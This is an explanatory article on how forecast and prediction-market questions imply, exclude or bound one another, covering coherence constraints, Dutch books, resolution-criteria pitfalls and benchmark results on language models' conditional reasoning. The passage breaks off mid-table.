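# Can language models reason correctly about implication and nesting between forecast questions?

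## What does it mean for one forecast question to imply, exclude or bound another?

A forecast question is about an event whose outcome is not yet known, and the answer is usually a probability. People have long answered such questions on forecasting sites and in prediction markets, and large language models now answer them too. Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, but some mistakes can be found earlier because questions about the same event are often logically related. The logic is old and fairly simple. For example, a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least five points and a 35% chance of winning at all has made a mistake, because winning by five points implies winning. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests language models for such mistakes. To catch them itself without flagging consistent forecasts,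 a model has to reason correctly about how the questions are related.

### One election, three questions

In November 2026 the Democrat James Talarico won a Texas seat in the US Senate from the Republicans, defeating Ken Paxton, according to CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). Suppose that before the vote a forecaster had faced three questions:

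- Will Talarico win?
- Will Talarico win by at least 1 percentage point?
- Will Talarico win by at least 5 percentage points?

These questions are binary. Each ends ("resolves") as YES or NO, apart from the occasional one that is voided, and its written resolution criteria determine which. The criteria for a simple "who wins" question can be short. The exchange ForecastEx's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2024) for US Senate races is two pages long. Questions about margins need more careful definitions. *ELECTIONMOV*, the exchange Kalshi's terms for margin-of-victory questions, defines the margin as the candidate's share of the vote minus the runner-up's, taken from the certified result without rounding. A losing candidate's margin is negative. Kalshi's questions use ranges that include their lower end and exclude their upper end. On a "5 to 10 points" question, a win by 50% to 45% therefore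 resolves YES and a win by 49% to 45% resolves NO. A win by 55% to 44% also resolves NO, because 11 points is above the range, but it would resolve YES on an "at least 5 points" question, which has no upper limit.

On a prediction market, people trade YES shares, which pay $1 if a question resolves YES, and NO shares, which pay $1 if it resolves NO. Somebody who thinks the chance of YES is above 60% expects to gain by buying YES at 60 cents, and somebody who thinks it is lower expects to gain by selling. This is why people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of about 60%. That reading is rough, because small bets can move some prices. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 87% of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional races had under $10,000 in trading volume, and that in most of these small markets for which current orders were available,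 a $100 bet would move the price by 5 cents or more.

One reason related questions matter is that several questions about the same race are now common, each with its own price. According to the same briefing, three platforms had opened 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races by 10 August 2026, compared with 463 in the whole 2024 cycle. The share of markets on who would win a race fell from 92% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, with the rest of the 2026 markets covering matters such as turnout, endorsements and margin of victory.

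We can compare questions precisely by listing every possible outcome of the event and marking those in which each question resolves YES. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, call the marked set the question's YES-region. For the Texas race, the outcomes can be Talarico's possible margins of victory or defeat. The YES-region of "wins" is every margin above zero, ignoring ties. The YES-region of "wins by at least 1 point" starts at 1, and that of "wins by at least 5 points" starts at 5. Each region lies inside the one before it, which is what "nested" means. If the 5-point question resolves YES, the other two must as well, but a YES on "wins" doesn't settle either margin question.

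### Four joint outcomes, seven relations

Two binary questions, A and B, have four combinations of answers: YES-YES, YES-NO, NO-YES and NO-NO, with A's answer written first. The relationship between A and B depends on which of these combinations are impossible. A combination is impossible only if the wording and resolution criteria rule it out, whatever happens in the world.

Each pair of answers to questions A and B (YES-YES, YES-NO, NO-YES or NO-NO) is either possible or impossible, which makes 16 patterns. In one pattern no pair is possible, which is absurd. In four, only one pair is possible, so both answers are known in advance. Six patterns allow exactly two pairs, and in four of those one question has a fixed answer. For example, if only YES-YES and YES-NO are possible, A must be YES. If neither answer is known in advance, nine patterns (one, four and four) are excluded and exactly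 seven relations remain: two that rule out two pairs, four that rule out one, and one that rules out none.

| Relation of A to B | Impossible | Constraint | Election example (A; B) | Name in natural logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | YES-NO, NO-YES | P(A) = P(B) | Talarico wins; Texas elects Talarico to the Senate | equivalence (couch, sofa) |
| Implies | YES-NO | P(A) ≤ P(B) | Talarico wins by at least 5; Talarico wins by at least 1 | forward entailment (crow, bird) |
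| Implied by | NO-YES | P(A) ≥ P(B) | Talarico wins; Talarico wins by at least 1 | reverse entailment (European, French) |
| Exclusive | YES-YES | P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 | Talarico wins by at least 5; Paxton wins by at least 5 | alternation (cat, dog) |
| Exhaustive | NO-NO | P(A) + P(B) ≥ 1 | Talarico's margin is 1 or more; Talarico's margin is below 5 | cover (animal, nonhuman) |
| Complementary | YES-YES, NO-NO | P(A) + P(B) = 1 | Talarico's margin is 5 or more; Talarico's margin is below 5 | negation (human, nonhuman) |
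| No logical relation | none | none | Talarico wins; more than half of registered Texans vote | independence (hungry, hippo) |

The labels overlap a little in ordinary use, because equivalent questions imply each other and complementary questions are both exclusive and exhaustive. In the table, "implies" means one-way implication, "exclusive" means exclusive but not exhaustive, and "exhaustive" means exhaustive but not exclusive.

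The right-hand column comes from MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* (2009). Natural logic studies valid inference in ordinary sentences without first translating them into formal notation, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. MacCartney and Manning wanted a computer to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but earlier schemes handled either containment (a crow is a bird) or contradiction, not both. They sorted pairs of sets into 16 classes by which of the four regions are empty, then discarded the nine in which either set is empty or contains everything. For a whole sentence, the set consists of the possible worlds in which the sentence is true. A YES-region is the same kind of set, drawn from a narrower list of worlds.

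They defend dropping the nine on the practical grounds that contradictions and tautologies are rare in everyday speech. This defence is slightly weaker for forecasts, because the answer to a question can become certain before the question closes. If a candidate withdraws, "wins" has an empty YES-region, so strictly by the definition it both implies and excludes every other question, which nobody would want a model to report.

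Relations also chain. Winning by 5 implies winning by 1, which implies winning, so winning by 5 implies winning. "Paxton wins" excludes "Talarico wins", which is complementary to "Talarico does not win", so "Paxton wins" implies "Talarico does not win". But of the 49 ways to chain two of the seven relations, MacCartney and Manning found 17 that do not determine a single relation. Two exclusions in a row are one of these. "Talarico wins by at least 5" excludes "Paxton wins", which excludes "Talarico wins by at least 1". From those two facts alone, the first and last statements could be equivalent, nested, exclusive or unrelated. They are in fact nested, but finding that out requires comparing their YES-regions directly.

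"Independent" has several meanings in this literature, so "no logical relation" is clearer, though clumsier. MacCartney and Manning use "independence" to mean that all four joint outcomes are possible. This differs from statistical independence, where knowing one answer leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Gebele and Matthes call two markets independent whenever they are neither equivalent nor nested, so the label covers both exclusive and unrelated questions. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, a study of the exchange Polymarket, use a definition closer to the table. They count the joint resolutions of two markets and call the markets dependent if any combination is missing. Their standard example is a state election with one market on the winner and another on the winning margin.

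### From relations to probabilities

Every constraint in the table comes out of two lines of algebra. Write p(YY), p(YN), p(NY) and p(NN) for the probabilities of the four joint outcomes, which add up to 1. Then P(A) = p(YY) + p(YN) and P(B) = p(YY) + p(NY). Subtracting one from the other, and then adding them, gives

P(A) − P(B) = p(YN) − p(NY)

P(A) + P(B) = 1 + p(YY) − p(NN)

Each logical relation between two questions limits their probabilities by making some joint outcomes impossible. If A implies B, then p(YN), the probability that A resolves yes and B resolves no, is zero, so P(A) ≤ P(B). If A and B are exclusive, p(YY) is zero, so P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1. If they are exhaustive, p(NN) is zero, so P(A) + P(B) ≥ 1. Equivalence and complementarity each rule out two outcomes and therefore give equations: P(A) = P(B) for equivalent questions and P(A) + P(B) = 1 for complementary ones.

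The differences between nested forecasts are also probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives Talarico a 55% chance of winning, 48% of winning by at least 1 point and 30% of winning by at least 5. These forecasts imply a 7% chance that he wins by less than 1 point and an 18% chance that he wins by at least 1 point but less than 5. If winning by at least 5 points were given a higher probability than winning by at least 1, the difference would be a negative probability, which no distribution allows. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single distribution could produce all of them, and a set that breaks a constraint is called a violation.

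Where there is no logical relation, any two probabilities are coherent together. Things change once the forecaster also gives a probability for both events happening. That number has to satisfy

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because "A and B" implies A and also implies B. The lower limit is the addition line again: P(A) + P(B) − 1 equals p(YY) − p(NN), which cannot be more than p(YY). With 55% on a Talarico win and 60% on more than half of registered Texans voting, the probability of both can be anything from 15% to 55%. Multiplying the two gives 33%, which is right only if the events are statistically independent. A forecaster who says 45% has broken no rule and merely believes that high turnout and a Talarico win go together. (The matching limits for "A or B" are the larger of the two probabilities at the bottom, and their sum or 1, whichever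 is less, at the top.)

A logical relation between A and B fixes their joint probability at one end of this range. If A implies B, both happen whenever A does, so the joint probability is P(A), the upper limit. If A and B are exclusive, it is zero. If they are exhaustive, it is P(A) + P(B) − 1.

Checking forecasts in pairs can miss an inconsistency. If three rival candidates are each given a 40% chance of winning, every pair passes because it sums to only 80%, but all three sum to 120%. When exactly one question in a set must resolve YES, the probabilities must sum to 100%. Kalshi's margin ranges would form such a set if they covered every possible margin, except that a cancelled election resolves them all NO. Nested questions are easier to check, because the whole chain is coherent if each probability is no larger than that of the next broader question. Every outcome that falls between two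 neighbouring questions then has a non-negative probability.

### Implication and evidence

Winning a swing state makes a candidate much more likely to win the presidency, but there is no logical relation between the two questions. In the 2004 US presidential election, John Kerry won Pennsylvania but lost the presidency, while George W. Bush lost Pennsylvania but won the presidency, so neither outcome implies the other.

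Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning Pennsylvania, a 50% chance of winning the presidency, and a 45% chance of winning both. A win in Pennsylvania then raises the chance of winning the presidency to about 82%, and a loss there lowers it to about 11%. The Pennsylvania result is strong evidence about the presidency, but the forecaster can still coherently give the state a higher probability than the presidency. Someone who mistook the evidence for an implication ("if you win Pennsylvania, you win") would require P(Pennsylvania) ≤ P(presidency) and report a violation that does not exist.

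People and models can both easily mistake correlation for implication. Saguillo and colleagues had a DeepSeek reasoning model look for dependent markets, then checked its findings by hand. The errors they describe include pairing the winner of a swing state with the winner of the election. A single possible counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to rule out an implication, whereas a correlation can hold despite many. Implication also doesn't depend on how probable the events are. Winning by 30 points implies winning, even for a candidate with no hope of either.

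Two forecasts can still look strange together when the events are correlated. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning Pennsylvania but a 10% chance of winning the presidency should explain why, and readers may reasonably call the forecast bad. But the pair is not logically inconsistent, because a joint distribution with those two probabilities exists.

### Betting against a broken constraint

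The traditional argument for coherence is that a forecaster with incoherent probabilities can be made to lose money. Suppose a forecaster puts "Talarico wins" at 55% and "Talarico wins by at least 1 point" at 60%, and will trade at those prices. A bettor can buy YES on the first question for 55 cents and NO on the second for 40 cents. The two bets cost 95 cents together, and at least one of them must pay $1.

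| Certified result | YES on "wins" pays | NO on "wins by at least 1" pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talarico loses | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Talarico wins by less than 1 point | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Talarico wins by 1 point or more | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The bettor collects at least a dollar for 95 cents, whatever Texas does. A set of bets that makes a profit at the stated probabilities in every outcome is called a Dutch book. In general, if A implies B, buying YES on B and NO on A costs P(B) + 1 − P(A), which is less than a dollar exactly when P(A) is greater than P(B). Gebele and Matthes describe the same trade for the 2028 presidential election, where A is J.D. Vance winning and B is a Republican winning. They give the payoff as exactly one unit, but it is two if a Republican other than Vance wins.

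The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems that make the trick a test of whether betting odds obey the laws of probability. Odds that break those laws always allow a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The converse, which Kemeny and Lehman each proved in 1955, is roughly that odds that obey the laws never allow such a set. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called beliefs "coherent" if they are safe from a guaranteed loss.

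Philosophers dispute how much this proves about rationality. A person with incoherent beliefs can decline to bet, may never meet anyone able to exploit them, and would make a sure gain if a bookmaker took the opposite side of each bet. In real markets, fees can also easily wipe out a 5-cent profit. Most of this can be set aside when checking forecasts, since nobody has to place the bets. Their existence shows that the numbers cannot all be right, but not which one is wrong: the 55% may be too low, the 60% too high, or both. A forecast can also pass the test and still be bad. Someone who had given Paxton a 99% chance of winning and a 98% chance of winning by a point would have been coherent but badly mistaken.

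According to the encyclopedia's discussion of the theorems, probability theory in its weakest form requires certainty only about tautologies, statements such as "A or not A" that are true by their form alone. "If Talarico wins by 5, he wins" is not a tautology in this sense, because its truth depends on what "wins by" means. A forecaster could therefore satisfy the weak axioms, give "Talarico wins by 5" a higher probability than "Talarico wins", and still face a sure loss. This matters for language models because the axioms don't identify such relations, so a model has to find them by reading the questions.

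### Three skills and two errors

Paleka and colleagues build this division into their definition of a consistency check, which pairs a relation between questions (for example, A implies B) with a condition that the forecasts should meet whenever the relation holds (P(A) ≤ P(B)). A model can be good at one part and poor at the other, so it helps to distinguish three skills.

- **Relation.** The model reads two questions with their resolution criteria and decides which of the seven relations holds. No probabilities are involved.
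- **Probabilities.** The model forecasts each question, and its numbers respect the relation. It need not be aware that there is one.
- **Verdict.** Somebody hands the model questions and probabilities together, and it decides whether they contain a violation.

Success at one of these skills does not guarantee success at another. A forecaster with a clear picture of the Texas race might give 55%, 48% and 30% in three separate conversations without thinking about nesting. Another might explain nesting perfectly but, when asked the questions separately, give the narrow one a higher probability than the wide one. The test by Paleka and colleagues measures the middle skill, giving consistent forecasts for related questions. A language model wrote the sets of questions, another model call removed sets that did not fit the intended relation, and the forecaster under test then received each question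 separately. It never had to say how the questions were connected. To judge whether forecasts are consistent, a model must identify the relation and compare the numbers, and it can fail at either step. It can also reach the right verdict by luck if it misidentifies the relation but the numbers satisfy both the correct relation and the wrong one.

A model can get a relation or a verdict wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a claimed relation or inconsistency that does not exist, as when a model flags 55% for Pennsylvania beside 50% for the presidency. A missed relation is a real one that the model fails to report, as when it accepts 60% for a win by at least 1 point beside 55% for a win because they are "two different questions". Getting the direction of an implication backwards produces both errors. A model that treats winning as implying winning by at least 1 point will flag the sound forecasts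 of 55% for a win and 48% for that margin, and will accept 55% and 60%, the pair that loses money in every outcome.

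## Why do questions that look nested sometimes turn out not to be?

Whether two questions are nested, or one implies the other, depends on their resolution criteria. Titles only summarize these criteria, so questions with nearly identical titles can have quite different criteria. Gebele and Matthes sort the differences into three kinds: the source that settles the answer, the time that counts, and the rules for exceptions such as disputes. Election questions can also differ in whose victory counts and in which tally. Any of these differences can produce the single counterexample that rules out an implication.

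### Sources, clocks and endpoints

Kalshi and Polymarket both run daily questions on the highest temperature in New York City, but they use different weather stations. Kalshi uses the National Weather Service's daily report for Central Park (Solflare, *Highest temperature in NYC on Jun 8, 2026?*), while Polymarket uses Weather Underground's readings for LaGuardia Airport (Orrery, *Highest temperature in NYC on August 6?*). A YES on Kalshi's "98° to 99°" therefore doesn't imply a YES on Polymarket's "98° or higher" for the same day, even though the questions look nested. If the high is 98° in Central Park and 96° at LaGuardia, the Kalshi question resolves YES and the Polymarket question resolves NO. According to Gebele and Matthes, the two places often record different temperatures.

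Even at the same weather station, the reported high can depend on which record is used. The brokerage Interactive Brokers gives an example of a day with three different highs: 88°F in the Weather Service's online viewer, 87°F in its daily report and 86°F in the hourly readings, which missed the peak. "87° or higher" would resolve YES from the daily report and NO from the hourly readings.

Sources also differ in when their day starts. The Weather Service keeps to standard time all year, so in summer its day runs from 1:00 AM to 12:59 AM the next day, according to Kalshi's *Weather Markets*. Suppose it is still 80° at 12:30 AM on 6 August, and a cold front then keeps the city below 76° until the following night. A source that counts from midnight to midnight gives 6 August a high of 80°, but the Weather Service assigns that reading to 5 August. "80° or higher on 6 August" then resolves YES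 from the first source, while "78° or higher on 6 August", which looks easier to satisfy, resolves NO from the Weather Service.

An event that happens by 28 February has also happened by 31 March, so the earlier deadline normally implies the later one. But two questions that both end on 28 February may end hours apart if they use different time zones. If a leader loses office at 11 PM Washington time that day, it is already the morning of 1 March in Tehran, so a question that uses Washington time resolves YES and one that uses Tehran time resolves NO. Traders argue over such details when enough money is at stake. Polymarket's question on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026 attracted more than $115 million in bets. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported on 3 March that payouts were on hold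 while traders argued about the timeline of the attack.

Endpoint rules can also break nesting, though this is a smaller problem. Kalshi's margin-of-victory ranges exclude their upper end, but under *NHIGH*, Kalshi's terms for New York temperatures, a "between" range includes both ends. "Greater than 56 degrees" excludes 56 under the same terms, so "between 56 and 57" doesn't imply it. A high of exactly 56 would satisfy only the "between" range.

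Someone who reads only the titles can also miss a relation that does exist. Saguillo and colleagues doubted that Polymarket's margin ranges for Iowa were mutually exclusive, since a margin of exactly 4% seemed to fit two of them. Polymarket's full criteria for a similar Pennsylvania range, reproduced on the data site Struct, include the lower end and exclude the upper end. If the Iowa ranges followed the same convention, no margin could fit two. Saguillo and colleagues gave their model the questions without the criteria, so it could not check this.

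### Whose victory, and in which tally?

"A Democrat wins Montana in 2024" does not imply "Kamala flips a 2020 Trump state", even though Trump won Montana in 2020, because the Democrat need not be Harris. Saguillo and colleagues found 28 pairs with this pattern and rejected them for this reason. According to Struct's copy of Polymarket's criteria for Pennsylvania, a "Democratic candidate" was anyone who was the party's nominee or had an identifiable preference for the party. Joe Biden had already withdrawn as the presumptive nominee that year. If the Montana criteria had the same wording, and Harris had also withdrawn in October 2024 and her replacement had won the state, the first question would have resolved YES and the second NO.

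Winning the presidency doesn't imply winning the popular vote, but it's often unclear from a question's title which vote is being counted. According to Orrery's *2024 presidential election*, the margin in Polymarket's question "GOP wins by 65-104" is in electoral votes. A YES therefore doesn't imply that the Republican also won the popular vote, although it may appear to. In 2016, Trump won by 304 electoral votes to 227, a margin of 77, with fewer votes nationwide than Hillary Clinton.

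"Will Trump win Idaho by the largest margin?" has a different gap, because its title doesn't identify the opponent. Under the full criteria on Struct, the margin is Trump's lead over whoever comes second in the state. A reader might assume that this means his lead over Harris, and invented results for two states show why it matters:

| State | Trump | Harris | Independent | Lead over Harris | Lead over second place |
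|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 65% | 15% | 20% | 50 | 45 |
| Wyoming | 70% | 22% | 8% | 48 | 48 |

If Trump's lead is smaller in every other state, his largest lead over Harris is in Idaho but his largest lead over the second-placed candidate is in Wyoming, so the question resolves NO.

### Questions that end without a YES or NO

Kalshi also had a question titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?". Under its terms, which InGame quotes, a departure caused solely by death paid both sides according to the last price before the death, though someone who read only the title would expect his death to resolve it YES. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Kalshi told users it had to avoid breaking US laws against markets on which people can profit from death. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* reports that Kalshi's question settled at 39.5 cents, while Polymarket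 resolved a similar one YES.

If A resolves YES and B is void, the implication fails just as it would if B had resolved NO. A void question also removes the guaranteed profit from betting against prices that violate the implication. If YES had cost 38 cents on Kalshi and 45 cents on Polymarket, with the same deadline, a bettor who thought the questions were equivalent could have bought YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket for 93 cents, expecting a guaranteed payout of one dollar. After Khamenei's death, the Kalshi share would have paid 39.5 cents and the Polymarket share nothing.

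Two exchanges can also disagree about the facts. Kalshi and Polymarket both had a question on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She danced, but it was unclear whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi cited the ambiguity and settled at the last price, 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. Polymarket's question resolved YES, and traders disputed that resolution. Accrue's *Will Cardi B perform during the Super Bowl LX halftime show?* shows YES as the final result.

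A checker is more useful if it assumes, as Gebele and Matthes do in their formal model, that each question resolves as its criteria require. If it treated every possible misjudgement as a counterexample, no two questions on different exchanges would ever be related. It can add a warning where the criteria are vague enough for a dispute. Unlike a misjudgement, a clause like Kalshi's on death is part of the criteria, so it belongs in the comparison.

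### Working through one pair

Polymarket's questions on Pennsylvania in the 2024 presidential election make a good exercise, because they look like textbook nesting:

- **A:** Will the Democratic candidate win Pennsylvania by 1.0%–1.5%?
- **B:** Will a Democrat win Pennsylvania?

The first step is to use the criteria to write out which outcomes resolve each question YES. A resolves YES if the certified count puts the Democrat ahead of the second-placed candidate by at least 1.0 but less than 1.5 points. B is also about who wins the state's popular vote, but it resolves as soon as the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC have all called the state for the same candidate. The certified count decides B only if they don't all agree. Each outcome therefore has to specify both the certified count and the networks' and AP's calls.

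The second step is to look for an outcome in the forbidden cell, where A is YES and B is NO. The difference in party wording is no help, since anyone who counts as the Democratic Party's candidate in A also counts as a Democrat in B. The difference in sources is what produces one:

| Certified count | All three calls | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris by 1.2 points | Harris | YES | YES |
| Harris by 3 points | Harris | NO | YES |
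| Trump by 2 points | Trump | NO | NO |
| Harris by 1.2 points | Trump | YES | NO |

In the last row, all three organisations call Pennsylvania for Trump, B resolves NO, and the remaining ballots then put Harris ahead. B's criteria would be awkward to apply here, because their opening sentence is about who wins the vote and the calls were wrong. CoinDesk (2024) raised the same worry about Polymarket's question on the presidency, citing the Chicago newspaper that wrongly announced in 1948 that Thomas Dewey had beaten Harry Truman. A lawyer or a token vote might eventually resolve B YES, but the stated procedure gives NO.

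The third step is to ask what, if anything, makes that outcome impossible. Logic would rule it out if both questions used the certified count, since nobody can win by 1.2 points without winning. A definition or a law can also rule it out. The Weather Service's daily report gives whole degrees, so "greater than 84°" implies "85° or higher". Winning 270 electoral votes implies winning a majority of them because US law currently provides for 538. A checker should state that law along with the implication, because 270 would be only half if Congress enlarged the House and the total rose to 540.

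The last row of the Pennsylvania table is possible because no law requires a news organisation's call to match the certified count. Three wrong calls in a race that the Democrat wins by more than a point would be extraordinary, but because they could happen, A does not imply B.

### Why "very unlikely" isn't enough

An implication is worth rejecting even if the only exception will probably never happen, partly because "very unlikely" is itself a forecast. If a checker turns its own forecast into a rule, it will report an inconsistency whenever a forecaster merely disagrees about the exception. The checker would also need a cut-off for which exceptions to ignore, and any cut-off starts to admit strong correlations as implications, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency.

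The size of the exception also matters relative to the forecasts. From the first section's identity, P(A) − P(B) = p(YN) − p(NY), it follows that

P(A) − P(B) ≤ p(YN)

so A can exceed B by as much as the probability of the forbidden cell. If that cell has a probability of 0.2%, then 0.5% for A and 0.3% for B are coherent, even though A is nearly twice as probable as B. Exceptions add up along a chain as well. Ten near-implications in a row, each with a 1% exception, can leave the first question 10 points more probable than the last.

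A cautious checker can still use the inequality. Suppose a forecaster gives A 12% and B 10%. The checker shouldn't call this a violation, but it can report that the two numbers are coherent only if there is at least a 2% chance of both a wrong call by all three organisations and a Democratic win in that range. Most forecasters would reject that once they saw it, and could then decide which number to change.

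Gebele and Matthes come close to this mistake in their case study of the 2024 presidential election. On Kalshi, "Trump wins" depended on who was inaugurated. On Polymarket, it depended on calls by the same three news organisations, with the inauguration as a fallback (Fortune, 2024). Gebele and Matthes describe Kalshi's YES-region as a strict subset of Polymarket's, which would make a YES on Kalshi imply a YES on Polymarket. In a footnote, they concede that the networks could declare a candidate the loser who then takes office. The implication would have failed in that case, because Kalshi's question would have resolved YES and Polymarket's NO. A trader holding the supposedly safe combination of YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would have lost both bets.

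They allowed the same tolerance when they instructed the language model that compared questions to consider "realistic" scenarios and ignore contrived ones. This is reasonable for finding trades, since traders take small risks all the time, but it makes "subset" in their data a looser relation than implication.

### Expert labels can be wrong too

Researchers usually check a model's answers against human labels, but humans also miss differences in criteria. In the study by Gebele and Matthes, both the human annotator and the automated method misclassified the New York temperature questions.

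The pairs that Saguillo and colleagues checked by hand and listed as valid are also open to dispute. One links the market on who would win New York in 2024 with "Will New York move right in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election?". They justify the link by New York's history of voting Democratic. Under the criteria on Struct, the second question resolves YES if the Republican's percentage minus the Democrat's is greater than in 2020.

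Biden won New York by about 23 points in 2020, so any Republican win there in 2024 would have been a move to the right. This one-way implication follows from the 2020 result alone, apart from the remote chance of a wrong call. Saguillo and colleagues define dependent markets more strictly: some group of outcomes in one market must always resolve together with some group in the other. These two markets don't meet that definition, because New York could move right and still vote Democratic, as it did in 2024. Harris won the state, as Accrue's *Will a Democrat win New York Presidential Election?* shows, but by only about 13 points. Anyone who had treated "a Republican wins" and "moves right" as equivalent, and bought YES on the first and NO on the second, would have lost both bets.

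The standard also shifts between pairs. Saguillo and colleagues excluded two markets on the number of named storms, although "more than 25" implies "more than 14". Their strict definition justifies this because the markets' ranges have different boundaries, so a season with 15 storms counts as "less than 16" in one market and "more than 14" in the other. The same definition should have excluded the New York pair. They also rejected "Democrat" as a stand-in for Harris because of a remote possibility, but accepted a pair whose stated basis was how a state usually votes.

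Another pair marked valid in their table matches a market on Pennsylvania's US Senate election with questions such as "Will the Democratic candidate win Pennsylvania by 1.5%-2.0%?". The listed wording doesn't identify the race, but the same titles appear in Accrue's *Pennsylvania Margin of Victory*, which is about the presidential election. If those are the questions in the table, the pair has no logical relation, since voters could have given Harris the state by 1.7 points and still elected a Republican senator. In 2024, Arizona, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin all voted for Trump and elected Democratic senators. In that case, a model that called the Pennsylvania questions unrelated would be right, but its answer would be scored against the expert label as a missed relation.

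## How well do models handle conditionals, subsets and thresholds in controlled tests?

The Pennsylvania pair in the last section was difficult because the criteria were long and the exception was obscure. Short problems with known answers avoid both difficulties and test whether a model can do the underlying logic. Even fairly small models now solve almost all of the simplest problems. They do worse when a problem takes several steps, contains an awkward negation or requires a calculation with dates.

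### Four arguments from one rule

Consider the rule "If Talarico wins by at least 5 points, he wins." Logicians call the part after "if" the antecedent and the other part the consequent. Somebody who accepts the rule and then learns one more fact might argue in any of four ways:

| Argument | New fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming the antecedent (modus ponens) | He won by at least 5 | He won | Yes |
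| Denying the consequent (modus tollens) | He did not win | He did not win by at least 5 | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | He won | He won by at least 5 | No |
| Denying the antecedent | He did not win by at least 5 | He did not win | No |

If Talarico wins by 3 points, both invalid arguments lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. Both depend on the same mistaken assumption, that "wins" implies "wins by at least 5", which reverses the original rule. As the first section showed, this reversal leads a model to flag sound forecasts.

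Ordinary conversation encourages the mistake of reading "if" as "if and only if". A child who hears "If you tidy your room, you can watch a film" will assume that an untidy room means no film. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this reading as something listeners infer from context, not as part of the literal meaning. Language models learn from text full of such sentences, so they could plausibly make the same inference.

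In short problems, models mostly don't read rules backwards. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) built 10,720 problems from the four forms and tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, on samples of them. They phrased the rules in 14 ways, including "if", "whenever", "all trains are bolts" and "the set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts", and wrote some of the problems with invented words. The models had to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid without writing out any reasoning. Their average accuracy was 97% to 99%, including on samples with the subset wording and the invented words. Half of the problems use an invalid form, so a model that read rules backwards could not have scored nearly as well.

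Gemma did much better than Qwen on problems with several steps. Kean and Boix-Adsera also gave the models lists of statements such as "All snicks are cumps" and "All blints are snicks", told them that Hannah is a blint, and asked whether she belongs to another category. Gemma was right 98.9% of the time and Qwen 73.6%. Qwen had scored 99.8% on an earlier version, but every question there with the answer "false" named a category that appeared nowhere in the statements, so a model could get full marks by answering "true" whenever the category appeared. The false questions in the later version either reverse a rule or ask about an unrelated branch, so reversal may not account for the whole drop. Still, the drop shows that a test can easily overstate a model's ability if it doesn't check whether the model reads rules backwards.

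Checking a finished argument is also easier than working out what could break a rule, which a model has to do with real criteria. Psychologists study this second skill with the Wason selection task. A typical rule is that every card with an odd number on one side has an uppercase letter on the other. Four cards show an odd number, an even number, an uppercase letter and a lowercase letter, and people must choose which ones to turn over to test the rule. The right answer is the odd number and the lowercase letter, because only those cards could pair an odd number with a lowercase letter. Fewer than 10% of people choose correctly.

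The forecasting equivalent is a set of resolved question pairs, each with one answer hidden. To look for a counterexample to "A implies B", we need to check only the pairs that show A resolved YES or B resolved NO.

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models 160 selection problems. Half used arbitrary rules like the one about cards, and half used rules about what someone must do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." A model had to choose exactly the right two cards to score. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got these results without examples in the prompt:

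| Model | "Must" rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |

All four models beat the usual human score, but their scores differ widely between the two columns even though the same logic applies to both. A common error on arbitrary rules was turning over the card that showed the consequent to be true, which Qwen3-14B did in about 29% of problems. An uppercase letter can't break the rule whatever is on the other side, so turning it over makes sense only as a test of the reversed rule.

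Prompting models without built-in reasoning to think step by step had mixed results. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.5% to 83.8% on "must" rules but lowered it from 52.5% to 45.0% on arbitrary ones. Gemma 3 27B's score fell on both kinds of rule.

Scores on arbitrary rules may understate how well models handle forecast implications, because "wins by 5" and "wins" are connected by meaning, unlike an odd number and an uppercase letter. Those scores are more relevant when a question's criteria contain an unfamiliar clause that the model has to apply as written.

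### Which way does the implication run?

Winning by at least 5 points implies winning by at least 1 point. Negating both statements reverses the implication, so if Talarico doesn't win by at least 1 point, he can't have won by at least 5. Negation swaps a question's YES and NO outcomes, so the narrower question becomes the broader one.

An "if" clause has the same effect. "If Talarico wins by at least 1 point, Paxton will concede that night" covers every win by 1 point or more, which includes every win by 5 or more. It therefore implies "If Talarico wins by at least 5 points, Paxton will concede that night." The second sentence doesn't imply the first, since Paxton might hold out after a close race. (This applies to rules without exceptions, and conditional probabilities need not follow it.)

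Linguists study these reversals under the name monotonicity. The natural-logic researcher Bill MacCartney found the constructions that cause them "surprisingly widespread", in a passage that *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) quotes, and listed quantifiers and superlatives among them. Many turn up in forecast questions:

| Wording | This question | implies this one |
|---|---|---|
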